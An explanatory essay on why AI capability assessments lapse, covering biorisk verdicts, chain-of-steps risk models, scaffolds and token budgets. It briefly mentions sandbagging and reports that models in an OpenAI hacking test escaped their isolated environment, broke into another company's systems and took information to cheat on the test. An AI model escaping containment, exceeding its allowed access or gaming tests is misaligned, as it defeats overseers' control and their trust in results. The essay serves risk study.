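# Why capability assessments of AI systems go out of date

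## What a capability assessment says and what it takes for granted

A capability assessment is a documented judgement, based on tests and argument, of what an AI system can do and what risks result. The companies that build the most advanced systems, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), assess their major models before release and publish the results in a document called a system card. The assessments focus on severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale hacking. The outcome determines whether a company releases a model straight away, adds safeguards first or holds it back.

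A capability assessment is a judgement about a model at a particular time. Part of it concerns the model itself, which stays the same until its developer trains it further. The rest concerns the tools the model can use, the people who use it, what those people can do by hand, and the defences in their way, all of which can change while the model does not. A skill that looked harmless at the time of the assessment, such as planning an experiment in detail, may then become hazardous.

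### Terms

*Capability* means what a system can do when people set it up and ask it well. Performance varies greatly with the set-up, so testers try to draw out a model's best, which the field calls *elicitation*. They may reword the instructions, train the model further on the task, give it longer to reason, or place it in a scaffold, which is software that lets a model plan, call tools, remember and retry. Someone else may still get better results from the same model later. OpenAI (2025) asked readers of the system card for o3-mini, a small model trained to reason before it answers, to treat every result as a lower bound on what the model could do.

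*Affordances* are the tools, access, permissions and resources that a system has in a given setting. For example, the o3-mini card describes a test in which OpenAI asked several models to place an order on a supplier's website, a task that a laboratory assistant would normally do. An older model, o1-mini, succeeded in all ten attempts when it used one company's browser-control software, but never succeeded with a different set-up.

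A *threat model* describes who could cause a given harm, what steps they would take, and what obstacles they would face. A developer uses it to set a *threshold*, a level of capability at which it has decided in advance that safeguards are necessary. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because of that comparison, this is a threshold of *uplift*, which means how much better people do a task with an AI system than with what they would otherwise use.

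### From a score to a verdict

Assessments of biological risk start from a threat model. OpenAI divides the route to a biological attack into five stages, from the first idea to release, and asks what a would-be attacker lacks at each stage. Test designers then look for a measurable substitute for what is missing, since nobody can run a real attack. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body of large AI developers, sorts these assessments into three types. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that its developer already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment checks for one ability, such as coaching a beginner through laboratory work, because experts believe its absence holds attackers back. In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless version of a large part of the route, some with the model and some without.

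The assessors then need a baseline to compare the score with, often the performance of human experts. If a novice with the model does far worse than a specialist, they conclude that the bottleneck is still there. At OpenAI, the scores go into a report for an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

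The step from the comparison to the decision involves no measurement. The score covers only answers to questions, but the verdict is about people and weapons, so assessors have to argue that the remaining barriers are real and will hold. Older safety-critical industries put more of this into the threshold itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that American aviation rules cap the probability of catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers instead use capability as a stand-in for risk, and their thresholds often leave out outside factors such as who the attackers are. Those factors then enter through the argument about barriers, where they are much harder to check.

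### The o1 verdict of 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company's rules at the time had four risk levels. A model was a "Medium" risk if it helped existing experts create a known biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat, and a "High" risk if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to do so. OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium. According to the system card, as quoted in Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models*, the model could help experts with operational planning for reproducing a known biological threat. OpenAI considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. It said non-experts still could not create a threat, because that "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace."

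A lot depended on that last sentence. A High rating would have stopped the release until safeguards had brought the risk down, whereas a Medium rating required nothing special. Written out in full, the argument about non-experts runs:

1. Creating a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skill.
2. People without training lack that skill.
3. The model cannot supply it.
4. Nothing else within their reach can supply it either.

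Only the claim that the model cannot supply the skill is about the model, and it is the only one OpenAI tested. The other claims are about the world. OpenAI left the last one unstated, although the conclusion depends on it. An automated laboratory that takes orders from strangers, for instance, would make it false.

Even that claim had only indirect support. OpenAI was preparing a hands-on laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, but released the model before the study was finished and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, written in a personal capacity by a staff member of the funder Open Philanthropy, reasonably proposes that such tests can rule out a danger if they are clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails them.

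The evidence was thin by that standard. The final model scored 81 percent on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in common laboratory procedures, while human experts with internet access had scored about 79 percent. A near-final version scored 69 percent on a test of tacit knowledge, practical skill learned by doing and hard to write down, but OpenAI published no expert score for comparison. Experts clearly outscored the model only on the third test, a set of puzzles about planning DNA experiments, with 60 percent against 39. Guessing would score 20 percent. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had built that test to see whether models could assist professional biologists, and it has little to do with hands-on laboratory work.

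OpenAI later published expert scores for the tacit-knowledge test in the o3-mini card. A panel of experts answering by consensus scored 80 percent and an individual scientist at the 80th percentile scored 63 percent, which put o1-preview between them. But OpenAI also made 108 of the ProtocolQA questions open-ended, so that a model had to produce the answer instead of recognising it among options. On these, o3-mini scored 23 percent, about the same as o1-preview, while the median expert scored 42 percent. Much of the apparent parity with experts had come from the multiple-choice format. OpenAI's claim about the model may well have been true, but the tests it published in September 2024 did not establish it.

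The claims about the world, such as the belief that a lack of hands-on skill would hold novices back, rested on history and expert opinion, which are respectable grounds but describe past conditions. Three months later, a literature review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), described formidable barriers beyond information, including equipment, materials and laboratory technique. It cited estimates that only some 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. The trials it reviewed had measured planning and information. One of these, which OpenAI described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates, and found that access to a language model gave no statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. Peppin and colleagues knew of no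 experiment that connected better information from a language model with success at the physical steps that follow. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its own assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get to a weapon.

### What changed in 2025

OpenAI changed the wording of its assessments before it changed the rating. In January 2025 it rated o3-mini Medium in almost the same words it had used for o1-preview, except that it now said the models "cannot yet replace" hands-on skills. In February it released deep research, a system that searches the web at length and writes reports. The *Deep research System Card* still gave a rating of Medium, but its summary left out the sentence about laboratory skills. It said instead that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that the company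 expected them to cross the High threshold soon.

Anthropic was the first to change its verdict. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections that it had decided an earlier model did not need. The threshold for these protections is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy allows it to apply a higher standard than it is sure a model requires, and that it had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the system as High in biology and chemistry, while stating that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully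 help novices. The *GPT-5* system card gives the same reasoning, and the *GPT-5.6 August update* records that OpenAI was still treating new models as High in this domain in August 2026.

Both companies attributed the change to their models. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks. OpenAI argued that several small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. Some of the improvement in ChatGPT agent came from its affordances. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested the system, rated it about the same as the earlier model o3 on tasks where consulting many sources helped little, and higher on tasks where it helped a lot. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten hard literature-search questions, while o3 averaged one and a half.

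OpenAI cited no change in laboratory work, however. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with ChatGPT agent and judged that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills, partly because the system's errors could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work. OpenAI therefore kept its old claim about the world in the same document in which it gave up its old verdict. It did expect the physical barriers to weaken. In June 2025 it had written that they "are not absolute" and that tools for making biological material were becoming easier to obtain.

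The burden of proof had also shifted, which probably mattered as much as the scores. In 2024, the lack of proof that o1-preview could help novices counted in favour of releasing it without extra safeguards. A year later, the same lack of proof no longer did, and ChatGPT agent might well have been rated Medium under the habits of 2024. The newer reasoning has since spread beyond biology. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

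### Mistaken assessments and lapsed ones

An assessment can turn out to be false either because it was already wrong when its authors signed it or because it became wrong later.

Weak elicitation is the most commonly suspected cause in the first case. If testers use poor instructions or withhold a tool that users already have, they will underrate the model. Safety training can have the same effect, because a model that refuses dangerous questions looks like one that cannot answer them. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse. Another possibility is *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently under test than in real use. Under the framework, testers can either find a way of testing that overcomes the behaviour or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored. Testers can also misjudge the results. Anthropic wrote that, for Claude Opus 4.6, confidently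 ruling out one of its thresholds was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

A lapsed assessment contains no such error. The testers used the best methods of the day and described the surrounding conditions accurately, but the conditions then changed. Running the old tests again will not reveal this, since the model will give much the same answers as before. Someone has to notice that the argument about barriers no longer holds. OpenAI covers some of these cases by requiring a fresh look when the existing report no longer reasonably applies because of new features, permission to fine-tune (train the model further) or release of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). The developer makes all of these changes itself, so it can easily see them, but it will not so easily notice a new service offered by another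 company.

A capability assessment goes out of date when its verdict no longer holds for the model that was tested. People may go on using that model without anyone reviewing the verdict. The release of a stronger model does not by itself make an older model's assessment out of date. ChatGPT agent received its own assessment, and its High rating did not make the 2024 verdict on o1-preview false.

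The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a bottleneck test with today's tools and pass the same test with tools that come out later, and it suggests treating results as valid for a limited time. Whether the first result was a mistake depends on whether a competent tester could have foreseen the better tool. For example, human experts used specialised software to solve the DNA puzzles in the o1-preview assessment. The model had none, and OpenAI did not yet let users connect it to any, so testing it without tools matched the conditions at the time. But the company had already said that it intended to allow such connections, and, as *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* records, it had not said that it would test again first. A month later, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, ran a pilot study that gave o1-preview and several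 other models DNA software and other tools. The models improved on a different biology task but showed no clear gain on the puzzles, so the study gave no clear reason to revise the old score.

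## How a harmless skill becomes dangerous when a missing step is supplied

A detailed plan is of little use to someone who cannot carry it out, and OpenAI relied on this reasoning when it released o1-preview. A harmful project usually requires several steps to succeed in turn. Its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, so the value of improving one step depends on all the others.

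### The chain model

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, treated a biological attack as a series of steps, every one of which the attacker has to complete. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the same structure to help from AI systems. Let p₁ be the chance of completing the first step, p₂ the chance of completing the second once the first has succeeded, and so on. Then:

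chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose that an AI system improves only the planning. The other probabilities stay where they were, and the increase in the chance of success is:

added risk = (new planning probability − old planning probability) × product of the other steps' probabilities

Tests of a model bear on the part in brackets. The rest of the formula describes the world.

The numbers in this example are invented. A project has four steps: planning, acquiring materials, executing the work and completing the project. AI raises the chance of a good plan from 0.2 to 0.8. Acquisition and completion each succeed half the time. The table compares a case where execution is very hard with one where it is fairly easy.

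| Chance of successful execution | Total without AI | Total with AI | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The same planning skill, in an unchanged model, adds 20 times as much risk when execution is easier.

Expressing the benefit as a ratio hides the difference, because AI multiplies the chance of success by four in both rows. Anthropic, for example, has compared the scores of laboratory protocols that people wrote with and without its models, and treated a ratio of two as a warning sign. That ratio will stay the same no matter how much easier the later steps become.

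Separate assessments can also miss most of the added danger. Suppose another company opens an automated laboratory that raises the chance of executing a plan successfully from 0.02 to 0.4. The AI developer assumes the old laboratory conditions and calculates that its model adds 0.003 to the overall chance of success. The laboratory company assumes that customers plan without AI and calculates that its service adds 0.019. These add up to 0.022, but the overall chance has risen by 0.079, from 0.001 to 0.08, so the two assessments miss nearly three quarters of the increase.

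*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves an all-or-nothing version of this result. If a forbidden goal requires two capabilities and two agents each have a different one, neither can reach the goal alone, but together they can. The proof is deliberately minimal, with just three capabilities, but it shows that checking each component separately, however carefully, cannot guarantee that the combination is safe.

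New technology may also remove steps altogether, which changes who is dangerous. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson assume that weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones but are less likely to succeed at each step. When there are many steps, a powerful actor is the most likely culprit, but weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits everyone most.

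A hypothetical example shows how quickly removing steps can shift the danger from strong actors to weak ones. Suppose there are 100 weak actors for every strong one, and that weak actors succeed at each step 50% of the time and strong ones 90% of the time. If each actor attempts a ten-step project once, the strong actor can be expected to produce between three and four times as many successes as all the weak ones combined. If the project has only three steps, the weak actors can be expected to produce about 17 times as many successes as the strong one. An assessment that correctly left out weak actors when the project had ten steps would then omit the main source of danger.

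### Cheap retries

The calculation so far allows one attempt at each step, but people can keep trying if each attempt takes little money or effort. At 2 percent per attempt, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13 percent, which leaves an 87 percent chance of at least one success. Replacing 0.02 with 0.87 for execution in the example raises the total with AI from 0.004 to about 0.17. Reducing the money or effort each attempt takes can therefore raise the total as much as a large improvement in skill.

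Repeated attempts raise the chance of success only if they are independent. A 2 percent success rate might mean that two people in a hundred can do the task and the rest never will, in which case most people gain nothing by persisting. The person also has to recognise success. Someone who has 100 samples but can't tell which are right can only pick one at random, which leaves a 2 percent chance of success. Each attempt may also use up scarce materials or attract attention.

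Hacking often meets these conditions, because software can repeat an attempt with little effort and it is usually obvious whether a break-in has worked. Anterola and colleagues collect results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten attempts. Two models released that April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished twice in ten attempts and Mythos Preview six times. The average number of steps was therefore a poor predictor of how often a model finished.

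At a success rate of two in ten, ten more independent attempts would have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one success. That figure is uncertain, partly because it is based on only ten trials, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. A real company might also notice the early failures and close the gap, making later attempts less likely to work.

### Ladders and gates

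The missing step can come from the AI system, another tool or the user. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno (2026) compares this to a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to carry out, not how severe it would be. The rungs are the resources the actor can draw on, such as expertise, money, equipment and access, and almost every actor already has some of them. AI adds some of the missing rungs, and whether the actor can reach the gate depends on how many are still missing.

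Sometimes the AI system supplies nearly all of the steps. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. People had set the task, but the models carried out much of the operation themselves.

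In other cases a tool does what the model cannot. A model may write good experimental plans but be unable to carry them out, and those plans become more useful once a machine can follow them. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and find that information is the main barrier only at the first. The others depend mainly on materials, tacit knowledge, physical operations or getting past institutions, so even much better information may change little while those barriers hold. But automation can turn a physical problem into an informational one, which AI is better placed to solve. They conclude that the reassurance these barriers offer is "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact."

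The user may also be able to supply the missing steps already. In August 2026 researchers reported using AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 were viable. As Musheno points out, the work took expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A novice with the same software would have had a list of sequences and no way to find out which worked. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. A model cannot give an ordinary person enriched uranium, but it might remove some technical obstacles for a state that already has scientists, industry and a civilian nuclear programme.

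Testing the model alone is likely to reveal the danger only when the model itself supplies the missing step. To catch the other cases, a developer has to track what other companies are selling and who is using its model. The ladder analogy is a useful reminder to ask which actor is involved, which a single probability for "execution" can obscure. It is less good at showing how steps interact, because each rung brings the actor closer to the gate by the same amount, whereas in the chain model a better plan may be worth almost nothing until something else improves.

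### Absolute and reachable capabilities

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a paper from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, offer a vocabulary for the way affordances change what a model can do:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any affordances at all.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
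- *Reachable capabilities* are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do after obtaining further affordances from its present position.

For example, a language model may be unable to add two six-digit numbers unaided, so this is not among its contextual capabilities. If the model can browse the web, however, it can find a calculator and get the answer, which makes the addition a reachable capability. Giving a system more affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but does not change its absolute capabilities.

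Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances, for instance by releasing it to more people or connecting it to new tools. Such audits would not cover changes that other companies make. For example, a model that can already order from a supplier's website can do more as soon as the supplier starts selling a new service.

It is also hard to predict what a model will be able to access. OpenAI had isolated its models from the internet before the July 2026 break-in, but they turned out to be able to reach it. Testers normally measure contextual capabilities, meaning what a model can do in the setting they have created, and then have to guess what it could do outside that setting. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature and report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

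### Whether safety is a property of a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that it may make no sense to call a model safe or unsafe, because the danger depends on so much outside the model. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to lure people to a malicious page or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is in the page or attachment, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

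They say much the same about biology. Like Peppin and colleagues, they argue that the main barriers are not a lack of information, and they add that most of the questions an attacker would ask along the way are about general biology. A model would therefore have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping an attacker.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse, such as email scanners, belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. They allow a few exceptions for output that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children. They want testers to give early warning of what attackers could do with AI rather than ask whether a model can be misused, since it always can.

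On refusals, they argue that a model often cannot tell a good use from a bad one. Their more important point for capability assessments is that nobody can say how dangerous a model is without specifying a setting. The chain formula supports this. In 2024 the point was largely reassuring because the other steps towards a biological weapon were so hard, but it will not stay reassuring if those steps become easier.

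Safety engineers have long held a similar view. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without the context in which it operates. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced AI models typically considers dangers not tied to one application, because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* suggests that people in safety-critical fields might do better with simpler, specialised systems, but this does little to help a company decide whether to release a chatbot.

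Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to the blanket claim that safety is not a property of the model. He thinks some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the way people deploy it. This is sensible, but it mainly concerns where to put safeguards. A stronger reply is that some capabilities are dangerous in nearly every setting. If a model can break into well-defended networks from start to finish, a malicious user needs little beyond access to the model and a target. The combined probability of the other steps is then close to one for a very large number of people, and an assessor can learn most of what there is to know by testing the model.

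Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that access is part of the setting. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model with advanced hacking ability would do much more harm if anyone could use it than if its developer kept it for internal use. Their estimates rest on assumed figures, but the direction is unsurprising. Yet the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal use, in an environment that OpenAI had isolated for the purpose. "Dangerous in nearly every setting" is still a claim about settings, so strictly speaking Narayanan and Kapoor are right. In practice, how much the setting matters depends on the field. The outside steps still account for much of the difficulty in biology, but in hacking the best models can now do many of those steps themselves.

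### Testing the chain model

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact chance of completing them all, even if the steps are not independent, as long as each probability is the chance of completing a step given success at all the earlier ones. Assessors rarely have such numbers and may use averages instead. Suppose that one person in ten can complete each of two steps. Multiplying the averages gives one in a hundred, which is correct if the two skills are unrelated. But if the same people have both skills, one person in ten can do both. Anterola and colleagues try to deal with this in biology by making separate estimates for novices, experts and other kinds of actor, but they admit that experts still dispute whether this is enough.

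Improving one step can also change the others. A better plan might prevent mistakes in the laboratory. If it doubled the chance of successful execution in the first row of the table, from 0.02 to 0.04, the added risk would be 0.007 instead of 0.003. But people who can plan a difficult experiment unaided have probably spent time in a laboratory, while many of those who can do so only with AI have not. These newcomers may be less likely to succeed at execution than the old figure, in which case the formula would overstate the added risk. Which effect is larger will vary from case to case, and a test of planning alone cannot show which it is.

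Attackers may also have several routes to completing a step, and the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that they all fail. With three independent routes that each work 20 percent of the time, that chance is 49 percent. An assessor who considered only one route would estimate 20 percent, less than half the correct figure. Closing one of the three still leaves a 36 percent chance. Anterola and colleagues think that some stages of a biological attack have substitute routes, which would make the simple product an underestimate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise warn against judging overall risk from a single blocked route.

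People who want to cause harm also choose which type of attack to attempt. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* observes that AI's help with planning makes bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks easier to carry out too. An attacker may therefore have no new reason to choose biology. Even if a biological attack becomes more likely to succeed, that does not by itself show that more people will attempt one.

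The calculation should account separately for the number of attempts and the severity of the harm. Anterola and colleagues define expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from a success. A thousand attempts with a 10 percent chance of doing one unit of harm have the same expected harm as a single attempt with a 1 percent chance of doing 10,000 units, but few people would regard them as the same problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between AI that makes attacks more likely to work, AI that allows more of them, and AI that lets attackers reach larger or better-defended victims. A newly supplied step can do all three at once. If easier execution also doubled the number of people who tried, the planning skill in the worked example would add 40 times as much expected harm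 as before, instead of 20 times as much.

Such numbers are easier to check in some fields than in others. Hacking leaves a record of breaches and losses, and researchers can simulate attacks. In biology, sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to compare an estimate with, so the probabilities are organised expert opinion. Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to propose a working numerical threshold for biological risk. They say that setting one would first require agreed estimates of how much AI helps at the stages where materials and practical skill are the obstacle.

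## Software that makes an already tested model do more

After a developer assesses a model, users can change its instructions, scaffold and tools, what notes it can keep, and how long it can work. The model may then complete tasks it failed during the assessment, even though its weights are the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it costs far less than the original training, so far more people can afford it.

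### Early estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews the techniques then available for improving a finished model and compares them using a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing power C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a similar model would need a larger amount, C′, to reach the same score without it. The gain is C′ divided by C.

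For example, Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, outscored the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computing power to train, so by their estimate the tools improved Toolformer's scores by more than 20 times as much training compute would have. The table gives one example of each of the five kinds of technique they describe.

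| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: a web browser for answering questions | more than 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Prompting: asking the model to think step by step | more than 9 | none | 10 times |
| Scaffold: an agent that plans, remembers and retries | more than 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Selection: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
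| Data: fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |

These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and each gain applies only to particular tasks. A calculator, for example, mainly improves a model's arithmetic. The figures also come from a time when models had few such aids. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step and use tools, so adding these aids today should improve performance less.

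The review pointed out that only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, while a great many people can write a scaffold, and this point has held up better. Because the developer cannot know in advance what those people will come up with, Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level of capability considered hazardous.

### Prompts, scaffolds and tools

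Rewording the instructions is the simplest change, and on simple tests it no longer affects scores much. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, describes a trial that ran one model on 198 science questions with several prompts and settings. The average score ranged from 74 to 80 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Scaffolds appear to matter more, at least for tasks that take many steps. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model has to fix 500 problems from real software projects. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a similar difference on a harder version of the test, where Claude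 Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming product.

The effect of scaffolds, the software built around a model, may be shrinking as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, found that published scores for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ranged from 23.2 to 38.8 percent depending on the scaffold. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was only 73.2 to 77.6 percent, and some of that difference may come from combining two models.

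Most such figures come from running each combination of model and scaffold only once, but a model's score varies from one run to the next even when nothing changes. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models with three widely used scaffolds, then ran many of the combinations again. On the 45 hardest problems, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of 445 problems, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons. Averaged over four models, scores with Claude Code and with a bare, single-tool scaffold differed by 0.2 points.

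Liu and Han did find some large effects, but these depended on which model the scaffold was paired with. One scaffold, OpenCode, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led the bare scaffold by 14 points with another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found little overall effect when it ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of task explained 32 percent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 percent and the scaffold 0.3 percent.

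Scaffolds make a bigger difference to cost. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, one model used half as much text per solved problem in one scaffold as in another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public results for 18 models on a wider range of tasks, including web browsing and scientific work. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold built for the task matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so a better scaffold can reduce cost as much as two years of progress would. At a given price, differences between scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than differences between models did.

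This need not contradict *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, because the comparisons are different. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold, and they concede that the specialised ones may be better suited to the test than to real work. The programming studies compared mature products that all do roughly the same job. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) supports the idea that the field matters. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the model rankings produced with different scaffolds was 0.85 on one test and only 0.15 on a test of web browsing, though the second figure is very uncertain.

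An assessor who has tested a strong model in a decent programming scaffold is therefore unlikely to find much more programming ability by testing it in another. But a cheaper scaffold can still make the original verdict obsolete if that verdict depended on repeated attempts being expensive.

A badly connected scaffold can make an assessment wrong from the start, rather than out of date later. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 percent with a complete one.

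Tools can change what a test measures. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71 percent of their attempts, models from two families downloaded the fix that the project's programmers had already published. Liu and Han discarded those runs because they wanted to measure programming, although a downloaded fix would have been just as good for someone who only wanted the problem solved.

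Memory helps mainly when a task involves more text than a model can take in at once. A scaffold can replace the early part of the work with a summary, or store notes and written guidance for the model to consult later. Liu and Han cite a study in which managing memory better in this way nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could take in only 20,000 tokens at a time. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that models read and write.) Models that can take in more text should benefit less on short tasks.

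### More time to work

A model that can keep working has more chances to explore, test its work and correct mistakes. Testers usually limit how long a model can work by setting a budget in tokens, and a model that runs out fails the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how a larger budget affects the same model's performance. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger budgets than usual, summarised each model's earlier work when it became too long, and let the models submit as many answers as they liked. The table shows the average gain over results at the largest budget that testers typically use.

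| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

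The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The programming figures are low because testers already use large budgets for those tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25 percent. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but a budget hundreds of times larger still made almost no difference. Extra work seems to help most when a model can check the result, for instance by running a program, and a model cannot check medical advice that way.

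Letting the model answer repeatedly also raised scores, by 6 to 17 points on the five tests. But McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the answers was right, and a user would still have to work out which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25 points when the model learned after each one whether it was correct, and 9 points when it did not. The larger gain is therefore realistic only for tasks where the result of an attempt shows whether it worked, such as a break-in.

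AISI found some of its largest effects in hacking. It uses the *time horizon*, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need for it. A model with an 80 percent time horizon of two hours has an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. AISI estimated that the best models had a horizon of about two hours on its hacking exercises with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure probably involves some extrapolation, since AISI said in May 2026 that the longest exercise in this set took 12 hours, but the larger budget clearly made a great difference.

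Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for severe harm. No model could finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a high limit than older ones do, so a test that keeps its old limit will increasingly underestimate them.

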